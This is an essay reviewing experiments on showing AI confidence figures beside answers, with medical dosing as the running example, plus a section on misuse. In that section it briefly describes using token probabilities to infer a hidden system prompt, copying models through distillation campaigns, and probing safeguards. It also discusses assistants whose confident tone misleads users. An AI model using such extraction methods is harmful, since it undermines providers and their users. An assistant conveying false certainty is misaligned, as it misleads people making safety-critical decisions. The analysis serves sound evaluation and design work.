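Every group in these experiments saw a percentage, so the results show that a calibrated figure is better than a miscalibrated one, but not that it is better than no figure at all.

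Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied misleading confidence labels on individual answers. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The advice came with a phrase expressing high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and misleading on seven. People's accuracy rose after the advice by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 on those with misleading labels.

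The paper calls the helpful labels calibrated, but the experiment varied something closer to discrimination, and its results suggest that discrimination matters a great deal. Some of the difference may arise because the two groups contained different puzzles. Participants rated the advice with misleading labels almost as useful as the rest (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale), so a developer can't count on users to report bad labels.

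Some evidence suggests that miscalibrated figures can help. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measured the gap between people's own confidence and their accuracy in the first and third phases of an experiment. The gap fell from 0.063 to 0.041 for people who saw an AI's original, miscalibrated figures, but did not clearly change for those who saw recalibrated ones (0.062 and 0.068). Fregosi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which exaggerated AI confidence sometimes improved performance. The first result may be useful for training people to make better judgements. But a parent asking about a dose needs to make a good decision now, and in Li's experiment exaggerated confidence made decisions worse.

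### Displays on medical questions

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on decisions. The researchers gave 192 people with degrees but no medical job eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

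| Scores shown for | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Word scores made people agree with the AI more often, but the increase was about the same when its answer was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) as when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the two effects cancelled out. The scores for the whole answer and for each step made people less sure of their own answers.

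People who saw step scores clicked on fewer links than those who saw no scores (0.32 against 0.56 per question) and searched the web less (0.25 against 0.34). But they searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People who saw a score for the whole answer also reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (40%). The group without scores showed no clear difference of this kind. The scores may therefore have led people to direct some of their checking to the answers that needed it, although final accuracy did not improve.

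Several things could explain the lack of improvement. The team notes that language models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident, and it deliberately did not select answers with good scores. The questions were also so hard that one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. With 48 people per group answering eight questions each, the study could easily have missed a gain of five points. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit from scores like these, but a better score might help more.

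Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American users of generative AI, but they measured impressions instead of decisions. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The right answer was a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, and the wrong one was 500 mg. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw source icons, a percentage, a confidence label, or wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

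Across the three topics, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator (85%) at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence indicator (30%) at 3.62. A 55-point difference in stated confidence therefore changed ratings by only 0.15 points. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by only about 0.15 points. People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, and the researchers suggest that confidence indicators had less effect there, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence in their test of perceived accuracy.

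Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. When the answer was wrong, people who had seen a high-confidence indicator lost more trust than those who had seen a low-confidence one. If an assistant shows a figure, this is a reason to err on the low side, though Li's results show that too much caution also has drawbacks.

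It is hard to know what such small changes in impressions mean for behaviour, because participants had no decision to make and no reason to study the indicator. But experiments on decisions have produced similar findings. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes mixed results in earlier research, including a study in which changing the displayed confidence from below 30% to above 70% had little effect on how much people relied on the AI.

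### Why calibrated trust may not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people who see an AI's confidence scores can trust it to the right degree and still make no better decisions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), this is because people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within the same range of confidence.

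Accurate confidence labels don't help a parent choose more correct doses if the parent's own guesses are less reliable than even the assistant's least confident answers. Suppose an assistant answers 200 dosing questions and accurately labels 100 answers "90%" and 100 "70%". A parent who would guess correctly only 30% of the time should follow the assistant on every question, and will get 160 right with or without the labels. Thirty of the answers labelled "70%" are wrong, but the label doesn't show which ones, so rejecting some at random would leave the parent with fewer correct doses on average.

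Now suppose a pharmacist would be right 80% of the time without the assistant. With the labels, the pharmacist can follow the assistant on the first group and use their own judgement on the second, getting 90 + 80 = 170 answers right, 10 more than without them. But questions hard for the assistant may also be hard for the pharmacist. If the pharmacist would get only 65% of the second group right, following the assistant is better there too, and the gain disappears. In a forced choice, a calibrated label helps only if people can use it to identify when their own answer is more likely to be right than the assistant's.

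But a parent can also look up the dose or wait to speak to someone. If there is time to check 100 of the 200 doses, checking at random would catch about 20 of the 40 errors, while checking the group labelled "70%" would catch 30. For laypeople, most of the benefit of a confidence figure probably comes from knowing better when to check or wait. Many experiments force people to choose an answer, and some give them no way to check it, so these experiments may not measure this benefit.

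People also don't make full use of the information in a figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 100 people solve visual puzzles in five groups of 20. Accuracy was 24.6% in the group without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with it. The group that saw the AI's probabilities for all the options scored highest, but these four groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the highest-scoring group's responses, taking the AI's answer if its top probability was far enough above its second and otherwise keeping the participant's. This would have given 69.5% accuracy. They devised the rule after the fact, so that figure may be too high, but it suggests that software could sometimes use the probabilities better than the people who see them. That favours using a score without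 showing it to users, for example to decide when the assistant should abstain.

With logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the results were very different:

| Support, with an AI that was right 60% of the time | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
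| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities seem to have made people more critical of all the AI's answers, right or wrong. People who saw them corrected more of the AI's errors but followed fewer of its right answers, and would have done better by accepting every answer. The AI's explanations helped people both correct errors and follow right answers, presumably because they could follow the argument and see where it failed. Each group again had only 20 people, and the paper prints the same test statistic for two different outcomes, so one of them is probably a misprint. The 25-point difference between explanations and probabilities is still hard to dismiss. It may not hold for questions about doses, because a parent can check the arithmetic in an explanation but not the rule of 15 mg per kilogram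 behind it.

### Experts and laypeople

Almost all the participants in these experiments were laypeople. The arithmetic above suggests that experts could benefit more from a confidence figure, because they more often have a good alternative to the assistant's answer. A pharmacist who sees "60%" for a child's dose may notice that the dose is meant for adults, while a parent may only become more worried.

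Experts may also be harder to influence. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues recorded participants' confidence before showing them the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted their own. The participants were not experts, but if a pharmacist showed the same tendency, it would be useful only if the pharmacist's confidence was justified. People's confidence can also follow the AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct.

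*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney et al., 2025) draws lessons for doctors from an experiment on laypeople. The researchers asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from facts about that person. One group worked alone, and four had help from a statistical model that was right 80% of the time. One of these four groups saw only the model's prediction. Each of the other three also saw either the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar people. To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes and used the tree's branches as groups. If the model was right for 65% of the people in a branch, participants judging someone in that branch would see 65%.

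Behzad and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw any information about the model's performance. Confidence figures and accuracy on similar cases both helped people judge when to trust the model, and accuracy on similar cases helped slightly more. The team chose the 40 cases so that the two figures were either both high or both low. Both were suitably low on four of the model's eight errors and misleadingly high on the other four.

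Four of the same researchers and a hospital doctor retell the study for a medical audience in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article with stronger conclusions. They say that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all, and that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original account conflicts with the first claim and only modestly supports the second. Showing information about similar cases is still an attractive idea for medicine, because doctors are used to reasoning from such cases. But the experiment tested neither doctors nor a language model, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which someone looking up a dose rarely does.

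Knowledge of AI matters as well as knowledge of medicine. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual short disclaimer with fuller information about the risks of using language models for health questions. Among their 500 participants, the fuller information lowered trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations), but it made people more confident about when to rely on a model only if they already knew more about AI. People who enjoy analytical thinking less became less confident. Readers have to interpret a percentage at least as much as a written warning, so a percentage may also help some of these groups more than others.

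### Numbers and words

People disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users about displays such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

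These readings lead to different actions. If an answer gives a dose, an interval and a daily maximum, someone who thinks 85% of the text is accurate may conclude that the dose is probably fine and one of the details is slightly off. Someone who thinks the system has checked the answer may stop looking. Eight people, all under 30, can't show how common each reading is, but their different readings show that a bare percentage is ambiguous.

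Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels partly because researchers disagree about numbers, with one study treating 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But people also differ over what "high confidence" means, and small changes of wording can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. Tian and colleagues' survey also showed that people may not read an assistant's phrases the way the assistant uses them.

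In Warren's experiment, people trusted answers with a verbal label slightly more than answers with a percentage. The answers were equally accurate and more trust is not always better, so this result doesn't necessarily favour verbal labels. A fair comparison would show people the same confidence level in both forms and measure their decisions.

It may help to state what the number counts, as in "Of 100 answers like this, about 60 are right." This wording can't be read as meaning that 60% of the text is accurate, and it makes clear that the assistant has not verified this particular answer. The developer would also have to define "answers like this", which would be useful. The phrase suits a corrected score because the developer can count how many marked answers in the group were right. It would be true of the base model's probability only if someone had tested the calibration. A developer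 could cheaply test whether people understand the longer phrase better before using it for high-stakes questions.

### Sources, track records and opposing arguments

Most users already check chatbot answers in ways that don't involve a confidence figure. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or checked what other people had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

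Links to sources can improve decisions if people open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a controlled experiment with 308 people. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance. Warren and colleagues add that people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some still over-relied on it.

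*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell when people checked the citations. A percentage could likewise make an answer seem more scientific, whatever the number.

There is somewhat better evidence for showing people a system's past performance than for giving them a general warning. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested how people used advice on lie detection from AI systems of low, medium and high quality. When they had no information about quality, they relied on all three about equally. When they had it, they relied less on the two weaker systems and no less on the best one. That is sensible, but while this information helps people choose between systems, it doesn't tell a parent who asks a good assistant about a child's dose whether that particular answer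 is wrong.

Palod and colleagues tried giving people reasons to doubt each answer. They showed high school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. With 25 people per group and eight problems each, the results were:

| Shown with the answer | Judgements that were correct | Accepted answers that were wrong |
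|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument in favour | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones is stronger than the table supports. The full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy, and every type of explanation reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

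People accepted more answers when they saw the full reasoning (64.5%) than when they saw both sides (57.3%), so opposing arguments may be safer when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. In the dosing example, the assistant could mention that formulations differ in strength and that the child's weight may be out of date, which gives the parent two things to check. But a language model can also write a plausible argument against a correct dose, and it may persuade a frightened parent.

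### The missing trial

None of these experiments showed people a base model's probability beside a tuned assistant's answer. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest with word scores calculated from token probabilities, but those probabilities came from the same tuned model that wrote the answers. There is therefore no direct evidence about how showing base-model probabilities affects people's decisions.

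A trial would be fairly easy to run with a family of open models such as Olmo or Llama. The assistant would answer short questions about doses, and pharmacists would mark the answers in advance. Every participant would see the same answers, with one of five displays:

| Group | Shown beside the answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Shows whether any display helps |
| 2 | The assistant's overall accuracy | Shows whether figures for individual answers add anything |
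| 3 | The base model's probability | Tests the first position |
| 4 | A corrected score | Tests whether the source of the figure matters |
| 5 | The assistant's stated confidence | Tests whether people use a figure better as part of the answer |

The second group, which is easy to forget, tests whether people simply become more careful when they see any number below 100%. If they do, a fixed label will work as well as the base model's probability and cost much less. The third group should see the share of the base model's samples that give the same dose as the assistant, because an average of token probabilities can hide a low probability on the dose itself. Every percentage should come with the same explanation of what it means.

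A second figure is most informative when it conflicts with the assistant's answer, but a random selection of questions may contain few such cases. The researchers could include extra ones, report them separately, and weight the overall results to reflect how often such cases naturally occur. They could then see whether people check the dose, ignore the figure or stop using the assistant when it firmly recommends 300 mg and the display shows 10%.

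Participants should be able to accept the dose, take time to look it up, or decline to act. The scoring could follow the earlier example, in which a right dose earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, with a small deduction for checking. The average score would be the main result. To help explain it, the study could use the separate counts in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) of how often people follow or override the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, since a single agreement rate would combine these cases.

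The trial would have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. For a rise from 65% to 70%, that is about 1,400, compared with 384 per group in Villavicencio's experiment. Answers from the same person also tend to resemble one another. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.05, the number needed almost doubles, to about 2,700 answers or 134 people per group. Five groups would require about 670 people, and a separate comparison of parents and pharmacists would double that.

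The assistant should also make errors at a realistic rate. Experimenters often choose items so that the AI is wrong on 40% or 50% of them, which keeps participants alert and makes the study cheaper. A leading assistant is presumably wrong much less often on common doses, and people who have seen 30 right answers in a row may stop looking at the confidence figure. Testing this would take more questions per person, ideally spread over several weeks. Researchers should not reveal the right answers during the study, since users at home seldom learn them, and should use fictional patients so that nobody acts on a wrong dose.

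## What displayed probabilities reveal, and how they can be misused

Anyone can read a public confidence display, including competitors who want to copy the model and businesses that want their products to look more reliable than they are. What outsiders learn depends on whether the provider shows one rounded figure for each answer, returns detailed token probabilities, or publishes the base model itself. Showing users the base model's confidence requires only the rounded figure.

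If a displayed probability is calibrated, it shows an outsider roughly how likely one answer is to be right. Someone who asks thousands of questions could work out which subjects the assistant is weak on. A competitor might find that useful, but so would a hospital deciding whether to buy the product.

Token probabilities reveal much more than the text of a reply. If the assistant replies "300 mg", the probabilities might show 300 at 60%, 200 at 30% and 500 at 10%. This detail makes the model easier to copy by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), because the new model can learn from the alternatives as well as from the chosen word. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an AI industry body, describes authorised distillation that draws on a model's internal probabilities or hidden states. Unauthorised copiers often have only the model's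 outputs.

Researchers have also used developers' interfaces to learn things companies meant to keep private. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered some hidden properties of commercial models. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies how an outsider might use token probabilities to infer a hidden prompt, such as the instructions a business gives an assistant before the user's first message. Detailed probabilities can also help people probe a model's safeguards.

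Publishing the base model gives outsiders even more access. They can compute the probability of any text, retrain the model for their own purposes and check the provider's display. The provider can't take the model back once it's published. Users don't need a copy of the model to read a percentage displayed beside a dose.

### How much a confidence band gives away

Suppose the display uses five bands, from "under 20%" to "80% or more". The most information that one label can carry is

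log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The label carries this much only if all five bands are equally common. If 70% of answers fall in one band and the others hold 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%, the average is about 1.4 bits.

Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Storing each probability in 16 bits takes about two million bits for every position in the answer. Much of this is redundant, because the model computes all the probabilities from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but the hidden state alone takes about 65,000 bits. For an answer of three tokens, the amounts are:

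| What the provider releases | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| One of five bands | 2.3 at most |
| A percentage in whole numbers | 6.7 at most |
| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each position | 960 |
| Probabilities of all tokens, without the redundancy | About 197,000 |

Five-band probability labels would add very little to the amount of data that copiers can collect from a model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is at least 600 gigabytes of text. A five-band label on every exchange would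 have added less than 5 megabytes in total.

The number of bits in a probability label doesn't measure how useful the label is. Someone copying the model could use the labels to discard doubtful answers before training on the rest. CNAS lists cleaning data and grading other models' outputs among the ways copiers already use American models. But a copier can do much the same without displayed probabilities, by asking the assistant how sure it is or by comparing its answers when a question is repeated. Displaying a rounded probability would save the copier some of that work and reveal little else.

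### What providers return to developers

Most providers already withhold token probabilities from developers who build on their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Of the 710 connections that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. xAI gave eight per token, Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks AI gave five, and the rest gave 20.

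OpenAI has restricted token probabilities for its leading models. In November 2025, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), both OpenAI and DeepSeek offered the 20 most likely tokens at each position. A year later, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model returns them. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those models can presumably still return them. Support in earlier models was inconsistent even with reasoning off. In tests that developers posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while requests for two failed on GPT-5.2.

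Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them for its 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to understand the model's choices and build more reliable applications. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still had a section on them in December 2025, but Google Cloud had removed it by July 2026. Developers complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 models had stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities and that this is "WAI" (working as intended).

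Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the field for them in the response empty.

xAI and DeepSeek seem to be more open, though the recent evidence comes from other people's software. Pydantic, which makes tools for connecting to language models, listed a token-probability option for xAI's Grok in March 2026. A DeepSeek library on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, listed one in September. Neither listing shows that every current model honours the request.

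### Is copying the reason?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give no reason for these restrictions in the documents above. One of OpenAI's error messages, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", only restates the rule. The companies may fear copying, or they may have a technical reason. Damani and colleagues found that the token probabilities of a reasoning model's final answer are a poor measure of confidence, so a company might reasonably withhold them to avoid misleading developers.

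In public, the companies have complained about others copying their models' text, especially the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract this reasoning that began in early July. The same day, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. To spot distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data.

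OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, again focuses on protecting reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on exact reasoning turned out better than models trained on summaries of it. By analogy, token probabilities should be more useful than a rounded figure to someone copying a model. Nobody seems to have measured how much more useful they are for a leading assistant, and doing so would be hard. CNAS points out that even the overall benefit of unauthorised distillation is uncertain, because measuring it properly would mean training a large model twice, with and without the copied data.

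Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor CNAS includes token probabilities in its list of copying methods. This could mean that the probabilities matter little, or that copiers would use them but the main companies no longer release them. So the lists are weak evidence that releasing token probabilities would be safe.

Withholding probabilities also makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated a model's token probabilities from its text alone, using up to 16 samples for each passage, and the estimates ranked the passages in much the same order as the true probabilities. More precise estimates need more samples. Estimating a probability of 60% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05², or 96 samples, whereas a single request would be enough if the probability were displayed.

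Withholding token probabilities to prevent copying also hurts honest developers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini lost access to token probabilities and asked for another way to score confidence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests repeated sampling for closed models but describes this as less efficient. If a provider sent developers one rounded confidence figure per answer, they would regain part of what they lost, and copiers would gain very little. The risk of copying is therefore a reasonable argument against releasing detailed probabilities but a weak one against displaying confidence.

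### Misuse by businesses and users

Misuse of the figure itself seems a more serious problem. Many people will see it in an app that another business has built on the provider's model, and that business may care more about sales than calibration. A pharmacy chain could advertise that its assistant is "96% confident on average". Customers would probably read this as a claim about accuracy, but an overconfident assistant could be right far less often. A business that controls the temperature can also raise the figure without improving the answers.

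A business worried about complaints might put a low figure, such as "60%", beside every dose so that it could tell an injured customer it had warned them. A low figure might also help it keep users' trust. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people lost less trust after a wrong answer if they had seen a low-confidence indicator. If 95% of the doses are right, the label misleads people about most of them and doesn't show which ones are wrong. Whatever accuracy disclosures the law requires, even a correct "60%" is a poor excuse if the app presents the dose as an instruction and offers no way to check it.

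Users can mislead themselves as well. A parent who asks about a dose and sees "60%" may reword the question until the figure looks better. Suppose the figure is the share of the base model's samples that name the dose, the true share is 60%, and rewording doesn't change it. If the parent asks ten times and remembers only the highest figure, that figure will average about 71% with fifty samples per question and about 83% with ten. The parent feels reassured without having learned anything new about the dose. An app could automate this and show only the highest figure.

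High base-model confidence in a common myth causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant correctly explains that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, but the base model gives an 80% probability that it does. The display would show about 20% beside a true answer. Someone could post a screenshot as proof that the company had trained its model to hide the truth. The explanation is that the base model predicts what people write, but that is much less catchy. A corrected score would be less likely to cause this problem if the marked questions included common misconceptions.

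### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest protection is for the provider to calculate the score on its own computers and send out only the result. Competitors then never see the token probabilities, and the business that built the app can't adjust the temperature. The provider pays for the computing, and everyone else has to trust its calculation. A hospital that has marked 50 answers could still learn how often answers in each band are right for its patients' questions, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones within a band.

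Scoring only answers that the assistant itself has written, in a standard short form, would also help, as would reusing the score when a user merely rewords the question. Users would then gain little by asking again. The software would have to detect when a reworded question adds important information, such as a child's weight, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

Rounding hides detail from copiers and random variation from users, but it can also hide differences that matter. If the top band is "80% or more", a parent who needs at least 90% confidence can't tell an answer at 82% from one at 97%. Dividing the scale at 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% would serve the parent better and still reveal at most 2.3 bits. But some answers will fall so close to a dividing line that a small random change would move them into another band.

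Limiting the display to short factual answers keeps it to the cases where the evidence is best, but leaves long replies without a figure. People who are used to seeing warnings on short answers might take a missing figure as a sign that nothing is wrong. A plain note such as "not scored" would reduce that risk but add a little clutter.

The provider should probably also withhold the probability when the assistant declines to answer, because there is no answer to score and users could interpret "40%" beside a refusal in many ways. But users then can't tell whether the assistant declined because it was unsure or because of a rule. The assistant can explain the reason in words, for instance by telling the parent that it found two conflicting doses and that a pharmacist could confirm the correct one.

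Outside audits of calibration are the best check on both inflated and defensive figures. An auditor would put questions with known answers to the finished app and count how often the answers in each probability band were right. With 100 answers in a band that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 3 percentage points. At 100 answers per band, covering five bands in each of 20 fields would take at least 10,000 marked answers, and more questions if some bands are rare. The auditor would have to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and repeat the audit after major updates. This is expensive, but a regulator or a group of hospitals could start with the few fields where errors do the most harm.

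This kind of audit needs only the probability bands that users see, so a provider can let outsiders test its figures while keeping its token probabilities private. But an auditor can't confirm that a figure labelled "base-model probability" came from the base model without access to the provider's systems.

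## Is a second confidence figure honest?

An accurate label can still mislead. "Base-model probability: 60%" may correctly report a calculation, but a parent could mistake it for the assistant's private opinion. Leaving the figure out can also mislead if the assistant sounds certain when its developer has good reason to think it shouldn't.

### What a flat answer leaves out

Suppose a pharmacist tells a colleague, "I'm 60% sure the dose is 300 mg," and then tells the customer, "It's 300 mg." The pharmacist hasn't lied, since 300 mg is their best guess. But the customer will reasonably assume that a professional who names a dose without qualification is fairly sure of it, and the pharmacist knows this is wrong. The case for disclosure is that developers do the same thing when they have a calibrated confidence score but show only the answer.

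The omission matters more when errors do more harm. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a parent should act on an answer with a 97% chance of being right but not on one with a 60% chance. A parent who reads the same confident sentence in both cases can't tell which answer to act on. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, the omission would do no harm.

Developers can reply that they already warn people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, mentions that ChatGPT has a general disclaimer asking users to check important facts. But the disclaimer is the same for an answer at 97% and an answer at 60%, so it doesn't help the parent decide which one to check.

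A better reply is that the developer has no score for an answer until it computes one, so it isn't being dishonest by leaving out an estimate it never made. This is a fair defence of a company that has never checked how often its assistant's confident answers are wrong. It is weaker for a company that has measured this for answers about doses, because that company already knows the tone is misleading. A company that skipped an easy calculation to avoid knowing the result would also have a poor excuse.

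The argument still doesn't establish the first position. It shows only that the parent must learn about the doubt, which doesn't require a percentage or the base model. The assistant can tell the parent "I'm not sure", or withhold the dose and explain why.

### Is the base model's probability a belief?

It is tempting to describe the base model's figure as what the assistant "really thinks", before training taught it to sound confident. But a base model predicts text, and its probability for a dose depends partly on where it takes the text to come from. Suppose it treats the parent's question as 60% likely to come from a pharmacy leaflet, where "300 mg" would follow 90% of the time, and 40% likely to come from a parents' forum, where "300 mg" would follow 15% of the time. Its probability for 300 mg is then

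0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60

If the developer puts the heading "Patient information leaflet" above the question, the model may treat the text as definitely from a leaflet, and the figure rises to 90%. Adding a heading wouldn't change a pharmacist's opinion about the dose.

The figure may also reflect how often people repeat a claim. If a hundred websites copy a wrong dose from the same page, a careful pharmacist would count them as one source. Next-word prediction does not directly train the base model to discount the copies, because the model must predict the text of every one.

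Tan and colleagues could estimate the base model's score from the assistant's internal states, so the assistant still contains much of the information behind that score. But a model can represent what people write without representing it as true. GPT-4 answered questions about common misconceptions more truthfully after post-training, so at least on those questions, the assistant's answer is the better guide to the facts.

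The strongest defence of the figure is that it can be useful whether or not it expresses a belief. If about 60% of the answers that score 60% turn out to be right, the parent can use the score as people use a barometer to predict rain. The developer then only has to avoid words such as "thinks" and "believes".

But this defence works only if somebody has checked the score. Without a check, the developer can honestly describe it only as "how likely the base model was to write this answer", which is nearly useless to a parent. Once the developer has marked enough answers to state how often such answers are right, it is in effect showing a corrected score, even if the correction is zero. Describing the score honestly therefore brings the first position closer to the second.

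### One answer, two messages

An assistant that shows "55%" beside "Give 300 mg" is giving an instruction along with a reason not to follow it. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a best guess can have a 55% chance of being right, but a company could use the figure to excuse the instruction.

The developer can remove most of this conflict by computing the score before the user sees the answer and having the assistant rewrite the answer if the score is low. For example, the assistant could write, "The most likely dose is 300 mg, but I'm not sure enough for you to rely on it." The display should keep the original score for the dose, because scoring the new sentence would mostly measure its wording.

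Cases where the base model and the assistant disagree are harder. If the base model gives 10% to the assistant's 300 mg and 60% to 200 mg, a display that shows only "10%" leaves out the most informative part. Full disclosure seems to require naming the 200 mg, but a parent might then give that dose because a model that nobody has approved for medical advice favoured it, and on obscure subjects the base model's alternatives are often wrong too. It would probably be better to write, "A second check favoured a different dose. Look at the package before giving any." This is honest about the conflict without recommending an unchecked dose. The display could name both doses for a pharmacist, who can judge between them.

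### Accurate on average, wrong for one child

A percentage can be perfectly calibrated over many questions and badly wrong for one kind of patient. Imagine 1,000 answers that all carry the label "80%":

| Subject | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common illnesses | 900 | 756 | 84% |
| Rare diseases | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The "80%" label matches the overall accuracy exactly, but the parent of a child with a rare disease sees it beside an answer from a group in which most answers are wrong.

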